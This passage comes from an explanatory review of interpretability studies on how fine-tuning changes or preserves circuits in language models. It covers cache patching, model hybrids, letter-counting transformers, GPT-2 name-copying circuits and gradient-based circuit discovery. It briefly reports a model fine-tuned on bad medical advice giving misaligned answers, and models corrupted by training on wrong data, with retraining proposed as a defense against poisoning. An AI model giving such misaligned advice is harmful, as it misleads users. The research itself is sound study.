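- *Capabilities*: extracting records into JSON, turning English requests into formal parse trees, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and of Hungarian words.

They patched either the whole prompt except its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer so far.

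A base model given the fine-tuned model's cache mostly adopted its conventions, although Qwen2.5 wrote in lowercase only about 48% of the time. Dispositions also transferred, but often only when the patch included the last token of the prompt or the answer itself. On Qwen2.5, the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the base model alone and 4.8% for the base model with the full cache. Fine-tuned models given the base model's cache mostly lost their conventions and dispositions.

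Capabilities showed the opposite pattern. The fine-tuned cache did not let the base model extract the JSON records or parse the requests, and it helped only partially with pronunciation. The fine-tuned models mostly kept these skills when they used the base model's cache of the prompt.

Loos and Eberle then extended the patch one token at a time, measuring how far the next-token probabilities moved towards the other model's. For conventions and dispositions, most of the movement came from a few tokens in the system prompt (the instructions before the user's message) and the chat template (the fixed markers around each message). These tokens are the same in every training example. Fine-tuning seems to have encoded something like a standing instruction in them, which the base model can follow because it can already write German or refuse a request. Ordinary prompting can also produce all four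 conventions.

### What the cache shows about task circuits

The transfer of conventions shows that the base model can produce the fine-tuned behaviour with its existing mechanisms once the prompt's representation has changed. This is consistent with fine-tuning reusing old mechanisms, but Loos and Eberle did not trace any attention heads, so the fine-tuned model might still use a different circuit to write German.

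The failure to transfer shows that the fine-tuned weights matter while the model is writing, but not that fine-tuning built new circuits for these capabilities. Fine-tuning could instead have strengthened old heads that work at that stage. The tasks also require some plain knowledge, such as the names of the JSON fields, which appear only in the training data. Partial transfer could also be scored as none, because one wrong field makes a whole record count as a failure. Caches can carry skills, since Loos and Eberle cite work in which caches trained for the purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

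The method would suit the box task. If Llama-7B used Goat's cache for every token before the last, it would have Goat's position information and representation of "apple", but it would still have to retrieve the word with its own heads at the last token. Any improvement would show that part of Goat's gain comes from how it processes the earlier tokens.

### Learning rate and full fine-tuning

Where a behaviour resides also depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. The main experiments used LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Loos and Eberle varied this rate for the German convention on Qwen2.5, patching the cache for every prompt token except the last. At every rate up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. But the fine-tuned model relied less on that cache at higher rates. With the base model's cache, it never answered in German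 at 10⁻⁵, but did so 64% of the time at 10⁻⁴ and 86% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. At high learning rates, either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights could therefore produce the behaviour without the other.

With full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about 60% of answers are still in German when the fine-tuned model uses the base model's cache, a very different result from LoRA at the same rate. Most of the difference disappears when the full fine-tuning rates are multiplied by 7.7, a factor fitted to these runs, to put them on a common scale with LoRA's. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the fully fine-tuned models answered in German at least 97% of the time, but the base model did so only 21% of the time when given their cache. Most of the behaviour therefore arose while the models wrote the answer, which did not happen in any completed LoRA run.

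Capabilities were less sensitive to these choices. Even with LoRA at 10⁻⁴, the fine-tuned model's cache transferred none of the JSON extraction or parsing to the base model. The contrast between capabilities and conventions therefore holds for what the base model can gain from the cache, but the finding that fine-tuned models need their own cache for conventions applies mainly to gentle training.

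### Exchanging the states of a text or of the question about it

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanged internal states at chosen layers and token positions, mainly between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. In one task, the models judged whether a German textbook summary came from a human or an AI. Classifiers trained on the models' activations could tell the two apart almost perfectly, but the models' answers were poor and SFT made them worse. The answers' d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if they rank the summaries the wrong way round, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. At layer 16 of 32, exchanging the residual stream at the summary's tokens changed nothing, while exchanging it at the question after the summary transferred the whole difference between the base and SFT models. At earlier layers, the summary's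 tokens carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

A second task used true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." SFT greatly improved the answers, raising d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to the maximum in Apertus. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's states at the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, although the base model still computed every other position and all later layers. The base model could evidently use a better representation of negation when given one, which is close to what Prakash and colleagues propose for entity tracking. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement was in the tokens after the statement.

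Apertus also shows a clear negative interaction. Combining the first 12 layers of the SFT model with the remaining layers of the base model gave a d′ of 4.15, the highest value the test could register and the same as the complete SFT model's score. The reverse combination scored 1.33, and the complete base model scored −0.87. The SFT model's late layers therefore add 2.20 after the base model's early layers but nothing after the SFT model's early layers, which already reach the maximum score without them. Zhou's formula, applied to d′, gives C = −2.20.

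Several of Laubrock's other tests gave no clear results. On short chat messages, the first eight SFT layers did not reproduce the effect of SFT in either base model. A task about fake hotel reviews was inconclusive. Shifting the base models' activations along the direction that separates true from false statements did not reliably change their answers more than shifting them along control directions. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on a 2% sample of its original SFT conversations, but this did not reproduce the decline in judging authorship, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

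### When a hybrid behaves like neither model

All these experiments are limited because a hybrid of two models can enter states that neither model reaches by itself, and so behave in ways that neither does. On the textbook summaries, Apertus with only its first layer from the SFT model had a d′ of 0.73, better than both the base and SFT models. With its first eight layers from the SFT model, it scored −0.50, worse than both. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two original models. On factual statements, which SFT had hardly affected, only one of 28 hybrids did. That is reassuring, but the models judged the facts well above chance, where a small disturbance is less likely to reorder the answers.

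The same concern applies to the other exchanges. Zhou confirmed that feeding a model's own state back into it reproduces its output exactly. This shows that the code works, but not that late layers behave normally on another model's state. When Loos and Eberle's fine-tuned models parsed requests using the base model's cache throughout, 17% to 41% of their answers collapsed into repetition. The lost accuracy may be due as much to the hybrid malfunctioning as to a real need for the fine-tuned cache.

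A hybrid that overshoots can also make a change look more local than it is. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model one layer at a time and measured the preference for the better answer in 80 pairs. The effect was largest around layer 8 of 16 and small in the late layers. If each patch replaced the whole residual stream, patching the last layer should have given nearly the instruction-tuned model's own preference, so a much larger effect at layer 8 would mean that the hybrid overshot the tuned model. The supporting evidence is also weak. In a regression that predicted the effect from the distance between the two models' activations, only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, meaning that a larger distance went with a smaller effect. Chaudhury reports that four directions reproduced nearly all of the effect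 at layer 9, but gives their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 0.986 in another. The paper also calls the tuned model both SFT and DPO. These results, from one pair of small models, are not enough to establish that preference training in general acts through a few middle layers.

Models can also exchange written text, which any of them can read without being put into an unnatural internal state. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct write out their reasoning on 77 addition problems, then gave each version the others' reasoning before asking for the answer. All three did about equally well when given the same reasoning, and all did best with the RLVR model's. RLVR therefore seems to have improved the reasoning the model writes more than its ability to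 use written reasoning, although a receiving model might copy an answer from the text. In a separate comparison, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for the RLVR model and 2.4 for the SFT model on the same problems, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant.

Dalton tried but failed to find the mechanism inside the models. Classifiers could read the carry digits from the SFT and RLVR models' activations about equally well, but moving the activations along the classifiers' directions did not change the carries correctly. Replacing activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases for SFT and 12.5% for RLVR. These tests could not show that either model used the carry information it contained.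 Dalton also did not test the pretrained model, so the exchange cannot show whether the ability to use written reasoning came from pretraining or from SFT.

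## Fine-tuning on tasks whose mechanism is already known

The effect of fine-tuning is easier to see in a model whose mechanism researchers already understand. If they also run the fine-tuning themselves, any change in the mechanism must come from that training, apart from measurement error. Researchers who compare released models instead have to find the mechanism in each one, often without knowing exactly how the training differed.

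In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the mechanism themselves using Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of their programs counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and the compiled model does this by attending to the a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's.

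In a second set of experiments, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to count letters in strings from a formal grammar, a fixed set of rules for generating text. Tokens at the start of each string specified which letter to count. The researchers chose how often each letter came up, so they knew how much the model had trained on b's before fine-tuning.

### A shortcut in the training data

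In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. A model could then answer correctly by counting a's, as before, and adding that amount. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing capability a *wrapper*. Test strings without the fixed difference show whether a model relies on that difference. The table gives the compiled model's accuracy at counting b's.

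| Learning rate | Fixed difference in training data | Test strings with the difference | Test strings without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | never | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| 10⁻³ | always | 94.3% | 2.2% |
| 10⁻² | never | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 10⁻² | always | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 10⁻¹ | never | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹ | always | 100% | 0.7% |

When the shortcut always worked in training, the model used it at every learning rate. Without the shortcut, the model learned to count b's at the two higher rates but not at 10⁻³. At 10⁻², it attended to the b's as well as the a's, so fine-tuning added to the old attention pattern without removing it. At 10⁻¹, fine-tuning disrupted the old pattern. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's capabilities therefore depends on a fairly low learning rate.

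The result also depends on what the model could do before fine-tuning. When b's made up only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining, the grammar model relied entirely on the shortcut, with 100% accuracy on strings where it worked and 0% on the rest. When b's made up 30% and the shortcut worked in 80% of the fine-tuning strings, the model counted b's correctly on both kinds of string. It evidently used the better mechanism if it already had one. But if the shortcut always worked in fine-tuning, even this model came to rely on it, and its accuracy on the other strings fell to 20%.

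Another compiled program sorted letters in its first layer and read out the letter at a given rank in its last layer. When fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ to read out the letter at a different rank, the model reached 91% accuracy by changing the readout and keeping the sorting step. Rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻² damaged the sorting step, and accuracy was only 29% and 53%, respectively. At 10⁻¹, accuracy rose to 99%, but the sorting step was gone. A model can therefore learn a new task well whether or not it still uses the old mechanism.

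### Bringing back the old capability

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues calculated which neurons most suppressed the grammar model's counting of a's, and deleted them. When the learning rate during fine-tuning was small, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. Some improvement is unsurprising because they chose these deletions to help the old task, but deleting a few neurons can hardly create a counting mechanism, so the original one must have survived fine-tuning.

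Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the residual stream, could usually still recover the number of a's. This is weaker evidence, because computing the answer with the shortcut requires that number.

Jain and colleagues also used *reverse fine-tuning*, training the fine-tuned model on its original task again. The ability to count a's came back within 100 to 1,000 steps if b's had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if they had been rare. As a control, they took a model trained to count b's and taught it to count a's, which required 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Recovery within 1,000 steps is a clear sign that the old mechanism survived, but the gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest.

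In one variant, the model could count a's after fine-tuning without being retrained. During pretraining, it had learned several command tokens for counting, two of which appeared only with a's. Fine-tuning taught it to count b's with a different command, and it then failed to count a's with that command. It still counted a's perfectly with either of the two a-only commands, provided that b's had been common in pretraining.

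### From counting letters to larger models

The same researchers also tested a 91-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, then trained it to write them again. Before this retraining, one fine-tuned version wrote twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, it fell in the fine-tuned models to a level the control never reached.

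Larger models show signs of something similar. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medicine sharply reduced its accuracy in mathematics, and that 13 of 14 model-task combinations collapsed on at least one benchmark. Its recovery method needs no training but uses the base model's weights, which could themselves supply the lost ability. *HyperRepair* (2026) instead attaches a small network to the fine-tuned model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. This restored general scores to 93.4% of the base models' average and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average in their new domains. The result is consistent with fine-tuning having suppressed abilities without deleting them, although the attached network may itself supply some of the recovered ability.

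Experiments on small synthetic models can prove that fine-tuning sometimes hides a working mechanism under a small change. How often this happens in a large language model remains unclear from them, because such a model has many overlapping mechanisms and its training data has no deliberately planted shortcut. Jain and colleagues present such experiments as a way to develop hypotheses. Most of their experiments also replaced one task with another, so they don't explain how a model improves at a task it can already do.

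### How GPT-2 small finds the missing name

The indirect-object task is a natural choice for that question, because Wang and colleagues had already traced its circuit in GPT-2 small. In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to ...", the model has to notice that "John" occurs twice and output the other name. The circuit has seven types of attention head:

| Type of head | Active at | Role |
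|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition and its position |
| Previous token | word after the first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | second "John" | uses this record to send the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | last token | picks up the signal and steers the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
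| Name mover | last token | attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | last token | attends to names and makes them less likely |
| Backup name mover | last token | copies "Mary" if the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads send both the repeated name and its position, and position has the larger effect. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

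### One hundred epochs of training

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 of these sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes over the data). They searched for the circuit again after various amounts of training, using the original procedure. The table gives average logit differences. "Added parts" is the published gap between the new circuit and the original one, both run in the fine-tuned model. The original circuit's figures are the new circuit's figures minus that gap, which assumes the new circuit did better. The epoch 0 row uses Wang and colleagues' results.

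| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Original circuit | Added parts | Size of new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | – | 3.10 | – | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 1.20 | 1.92% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 2.20 | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 1.48 | 1.98% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 15.82 | 0.91 | 2.08% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 0.37 | 2.25% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 22.40 | 0.35 | 2.41% |
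| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 0.41 | 2.68% |

By epoch 3, the full model had gained 8.00 and the original circuit 6.20, or 78% as much. By epoch 100, the original circuit's gain was 99% of the full model's. In Goat, the corresponding figure for the box task was a little under half. The improvement in GPT-2 therefore came mainly from the original circuit, much more clearly than in the Llama-7B study.

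The circuit grew by 40% between epochs 1 and 100, yet the contribution of its added parts fell from a peak of 2.20 to 0.41. One explanation is that later additions have very small effects. Another is redundancy. Chhabra and colleagues found signs of this when they measured *self-repair*, the part of an ablated head's contribution that other heads make up:

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

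If a head directly contributes 3 and removing it lowers the total by only 1, self-repair is 2. For the name mover L9H9, self-repair rose roughly in line with training until the trend changed abruptly. The added heads may therefore do more in the intact model than we would infer from the 0.41 figure.

### Stronger heads, new heads and promoted backups

Chhabra and colleagues call the process *circuit amplification* and trace it to three changes. First, the original heads became stronger. After fine-tuning, L9H9 attended less to "John" and wrote "Mary" more strongly to the output, and other name movers changed in the same way. Ablating the original heads of each type also reduced the logit difference by more than before. The ablation result is less convincing because the logit difference had already tripled by epoch 3, so heads that contributed the same share of it would still show a larger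 absolute effect.

Fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit that had the same functions as existing types. As in the Llama-7B study, some of these heads may have been just below the cut-off before fine-tuning.

Third, some backup heads began to copy the name even when the regular name movers were intact. L10H10's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three epochs, and its attention came to resemble a name mover's. Since it already contributed before training, this may be better described as strengthening than as a new role. L10H10 was already in the original circuit, so gains from such backup heads count towards that circuit in the table.

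Fine-tuning also strengthened the negative name movers, even after long training. This is surprising because these heads work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggested that such heads hedge the prediction to limit the loss when the model is wrong, but hedging would help little on training data where the answer is always the other name. Chhabra and colleagues point to research linking these heads to self-repair, which also increased with fine-tuning. The result is evidence against a general rule that fine-tuning improves a circuit by weakening the heads that work against it, though this may have happened in Goat.

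This account may be missing a contribution from the MLPs. Only the first layer's MLP contributed much to the task on its own, before or after fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not do the task when they removed all the later MLPs together. Testing MLPs one at a time could therefore miss an improvement that comes from several of them together.

### Patching only where a head attends

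Chhabra and colleagues also used a narrower form of CMAP that transplants a head's attention pattern instead of its output. The base model receives the fine-tuned model's attention weights Aᵢⱼ but keeps its own W_V and W_O. If the logit difference rises, better attention must account for at least part of the gain from fine-tuning.

The patch improved the performance of every head in the original circuit. The base model's heads could therefore use the new attention patterns without changing what they copy. As with CMAP in general, though, the improvement could come from upstream. A name mover may attend more sharply to "Mary" only because the S-inhibition heads send it a stronger signal.

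### Other training data and a second task

The researchers also examined versions of GPT-2 small trained on other data. The average logit difference was 3.56 in the base model, 5.39 in a version trained to follow instructions, 4.50 in one trained on mathematics papers and 3.46 in one trained on Wikipedia text. The first two versions therefore improved on the task without being trained on it, as Goat did on the box task. In all three versions, the circuits had a faithfulness of at least 97% and were about the same size as after one epoch of training on the task itself. Others had released most of these models, so the comparison is less controlled than the main experiment.

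The *greater-than* task provides a second known circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the full model scored 95%. Its circuit alone scored 84%, about the same as the full base model. The circuit was similar to the original, but its parts had larger effects. The average output of attention head L9H1 in favour of the starting year's digits rose from 17.31 to 36.72. MLP 9, which favours later years over earlier ones, separated some years by up to 140 units, compared with about 40 before.

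The MLPs are clearly part of the mechanism in this task, so amplification isn't limited to attention heads. Chhabra and colleagues found this circuit with an automatic method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, whereas they searched for the indirect-object circuit by hand. A hand search for the seven known types of head could easily assign a new head to one of them, so it is reassuring that the automatic method gave a similar result.

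### Training on wrong answers

To see how fine-tuning damages a mechanism, Chhabra and colleagues made three corrupted versions of the indirect-object data. In the running example, the changes would look like this:

- *Random answer*: "John handed a drink to Stephanie", with a name that doesn't appear earlier.
- *Subject as answer*: "John handed a drink to John".
- *No repeated name*: "Tim handed a drink to Mary", after a first clause about Mary and John.

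Training on random answers mostly removed the model's preference for the correct name. After three epochs, on a sentence about John and Mary, the logit was 21.70 for the correct answer, "Mary", and 21.40 for "Elizabeth", making "Mary" only 1.35 times as likely. The name mover heads had lost their ability to copy the correct name. The S-inhibition heads now steered them away from both names in the sentence instead of only the subject's.

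When the model was fine-tuned to give the subject as the answer, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name movers still copied a name from the text, but they now copied "John" instead of "Mary", and the negative name movers switched to opposing "John". Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect.

Fine-tuning on data without a repeated name left the circuit essentially unchanged. This makes sense because those sentences contain no duplicate for the heads to detect, so training never penalises them for signalling one.

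Chhabra and colleagues describe the damage from the first two datasets as localized. When they patched attention patterns from the corrupted model into the base model, the largest effects came from heads in the original circuit. But this test measures only effects on the indirect-object task. Fine-tuning could have changed many heads that serve other purposes, and those changes would hardly affect the results.

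There were also some new heads, such as L8H11, which began to copy the subject. Patching its attention pattern into the base model reduced performance, but patching its whole output increased it. Chhabra and colleagues' explanation is that the pattern has a negative effect, the copied content has a positive one, and the total is negative. That can't be the full explanation, because a head's output already combines the two, so a negative total would mean that patching the output should also have reduced performance.

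On the greater-than task, the model was fine-tuned to give earlier years, and after three epochs it scored −97%. Most attention heads were no longer in the circuit, and MLP 9 now favoured earlier years, so here too the fine-tuned model used an old component for the opposite purpose.

### Retraining on clean data

Further training on the clean data restored performance on both tasks. For the indirect-object task, three to five epochs were enough to bring back a circuit similar to the original. Its faithfulness was 95% when the corrupted data had used random names as answers and 96% when it had used the subject. L9H9 copied the right name again, more strongly than before the corruption. The greater-than score returned to 94%, and the circuit again included heads it had lost, such as L9H1.

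Chhabra and colleagues call this *neuroplasticity* and suggest that retraining on clean data could defend against poisoned training data. The same heads returned to the same roles, which is good evidence that something of the original mechanism remained in the weights. The evidence would be stronger with a control like the one Jain and colleagues used, a model that had never learned the task. Without that control, it is hard to say how much faster the corrupted model relearned the task than a new model would have learned it.

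A behaviour can also return when training has barely undone the earlier change. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited models' weights to change their behaviour and then fine-tuned them. In some runs the behaviour largely reverted, yet training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. About 93% of the update that fell on the edited direction pointed away from the change that would have undone the edit. GPT-2's recovered circuit may likewise depend on weights that differ from the originals, even where the heads have the same functions.

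### A small model that had already learned the task

GPT-2 small almost always chose the right name over the wrong one before fine-tuning, so training could hardly improve that choice. Fine-tuning mostly raised the model's confidence, from odds of about 35 to 1 to over 100,000 to 1 by epoch 3. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, before fine-tuning, probably because it also counts an answer as wrong when another word ranks above both names. Chhabra and colleagues report logit differences but not accuracy, so it is unclear how many of those errors fine-tuning corrected.

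When a model already has a nearly perfect mechanism for a task, there is little need for fine-tuning to build another. Strengthening the name movers directly reduces the training loss. The result might be very different on a task where the model starts with low accuracy.

The results come from one architecture. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 medium handles names with a broadly similar circuit, but with one active negative mover head, which appears to lower the logit of the subject directly. This head was the most important one for getting the answer right, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely. The finding that heads opposing the answer grow may therefore not carry over even to GPT-2 medium.

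The training and test sentences also came from the same templates. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small's mechanism works by detecting repetition, so an extra sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", can make it fail. With such a sentence, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead. Running the fine-tuned models on these sentences would be a simple test of amplification. If they made the same mistake, that would support the claim that they use the old mechanism. If they didn't, training would have changed more than the strength of the circuit.

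## Fine-tuning on tasks the base model does badly

GPT-2 small preferred the right name in over 99% of sentences before Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned it, so it hardly needed a new mechanism. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies may have found preserved mechanisms because they used tasks the base model already did well, or fine-tuned on general data instead of data for the task. People usually fine-tune a model on a task because the model does it badly, so there may be no good mechanism to preserve.

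The objection applies more to GPT-2 small than to Llama-7B, which answered 66% of the box questions correctly and so had plenty of room to improve. To test the objection, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after training with LoRA rank 32.

| Task | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
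| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 12 + 7 = | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | as above, with larger numbers | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 26 * 15 = | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201 for the next x | 32.0% | 98.6% |

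The gains are much larger than Goat's 16 percentage points on the box task. But the starting points vary a lot, and a model that gets 47% of sums right probably already has some mechanism for addition.

### Scoring every edge with gradients

Patching each edge separately is very slow. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost at two forward passes per edge for every prompt. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) instead estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. Wang and colleagues used a version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG. For the problem "12 + 7 =", it works like this:

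1. Write a corrupted prompt that changes the operation, such as "12 − 7 =".
2. Run the model on both prompts and save what each edge carries, e_clean and e_corr.
3. Take m points on the way from the corrupted version to the clean one. At each point, compute the gradient of L, a measure of the model's output, with respect to the edge's activation.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference between the two saved activations:

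score = |(e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ)|, for k = 1 to m

5. Average the scores over many problems and keep the edges with the highest ones.

Plain EAP can miss an important edge because it uses only the gradient at the clean prompt. Suppose an edge has a value of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output measure rises one-for-one with this value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching the edge would lower the measure by 1, but the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. With m = 5, EAP-IG averages the slopes at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

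*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, gives another reason to use it. The KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models' next-token probabilities is a convenient output measure for any task. On the clean prompt these probabilities are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and plain EAP would score every edge at zero.

EAP-IG is still an approximation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that it weights every step equally, even steps in which the edge's activation hardly changes. When they weighted each gradient by the change in activation in its step, the circuits found in different samples of the data overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

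### Nodes mostly stay and edges change

Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. Earlier work had used 1% to 2%, but they expected harder tasks and a larger model to need more. They define faithfulness as

(1 − |F(model) − F(circuit)| / F(model)) × 100%

so a circuit loses points for doing better than the full model as well as for doing worse. (They name KL divergence as the measure behind F but don't specify which outputs it compares. The full model's divergence from itself would be zero, which would make the formula undefined.) Before fine-tuning, faithfulness was 77.5% for addition and subtraction and above 80% for the other tasks. It stayed above 80% for most tasks at all ten later checkpoints.

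To measure how much the circuit changed, they counted the nodes or edges that differed between one checkpoint and the next:

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (number changed from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (number in the initial circuit) × 100%

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes for addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, while the early layers changed very little. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers. Edges also changed more than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, changed most, but three models from different families are too few to attribute this to size.

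Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the edges into a new circuit, whereas earlier studies found that it mostly adds components to the old one.

### Turnover from the cut-off

The 5% budget makes some of this reorganisation unavoidable, because an edge can enter the circuit only if another leaves. Suppose the circuit has 100 edges, and fine-tuning strengthens 20 edges outside it without weakening any inside. If those 20 now outrank the 20 weakest edges in the circuit, the comparison will show 20 additions and 20 deletions, even though none of the deleted edges weakened. Prakash and colleagues did not fix the circuit's size (Goat's has 175 entries and Llama's has 72), so the same change could have appeared in their study as 20 additions and no deletions. Part of the disagreement over whether circuits grow or reorganise therefore comes from how researchers set the cut-off.

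The difference between nodes and edges is also partly due to how circuits are defined, since a node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If each edge had an independent 30% chance of dropping out, a node with four edges would lose all of them less than 1% of the time. Edges would therefore change faster than nodes even if fine-tuning only moved edge scores slightly around the cut-off, so a rate of change two or three times higher for edges is not by itself evidence of rewiring.

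The paper's robustness scores could provide a baseline. Wang and colleagues altered 10% to 90% of the problems, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and searched for the circuit again in the same model. The robustness score is the Jaccard similarity J of the two circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. If the circuits are the same size, the additions and deletions together come to

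2(1 − J) / (1 + J)

as a share of the original circuit. A robustness score of 0.8 would therefore correspond to a turnover of 22% without any fine-tuning, and a score of 0.6 to a turnover of 50%. Wang and colleagues found that circuits in the pretrained and fine-tuned models were much more robust than those in a randomly initialised model, but they did not compare the robustness scores with the change rates. Only turnover beyond this baseline would be good evidence of rewiring. The baseline may be somewhat too high, since they probably used the same held-out problems at every checkpoint, which would remove some of the noise.

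Turnover fell steadily as training went on and accuracy levelled off, so it seems to follow changes in the weights. But those changes may have been small, because Méloux and colleagues warn that selecting a circuit can turn small fluctuations in scores into large differences in structure. As with recruited heads, one can check this by looking up the scores of the added and deleted edges in both models.

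The overlap between circuits for different tasks would be another useful comparison. Of the 100 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction, 51 are also among the top 100 for multiplication and division, and 42 are among the top 100 for sequences. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of a circuit's top edges stay the same after fine-tuning. If only half did, the circuits before and after fine-tuning would be about as different as the circuits for the two kinds of arithmetic.

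### Why both results can hold

These findings do not contradict the entity-tracking result. Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and kept every MLP, so their count of shared heads does not measure whether individual edges survived. The nodes in Pythia were fairly stable, which is consistent with their result.

Heads can also persist while their edges change. This may have happened to the five heads that the search placed in group A in Llama but in group B in Goat. Comparing nodes would count these heads as preserved, even though comparing edges could show both lost and gained edges. The overall route through the four groups stayed the same, but many connections between individual heads could still have changed.

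It is also unclear whether the base model's low accuracy caused the edge turnover. Wang and colleagues did not apply their method to a task that Pythia already did well, so the contrast with earlier studies could come from the method instead. Chhabra and colleagues' results give Wang and colleagues' explanation some support. Chhabra and colleagues also used gradients to find edges, and they recovered a similar but stronger circuit after fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, but they did not count how many edges changed.

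The addition problems offer a fairer test. Before fine-tuning, Pythia's accuracy is 24.9% for numbers up to 200 and falls to 9.9% for numbers up to 500. Wang and colleagues trained on all of these ranges for the same number of epochs, so if low accuracy leads to more rewiring, the change rates should be higher for larger ranges. They plot the rates for each range but don't discuss whether this happens. The only trend they describe is that the edges of the fine-tuned circuit become more concentrated.

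### A faithful circuit for wrong answers

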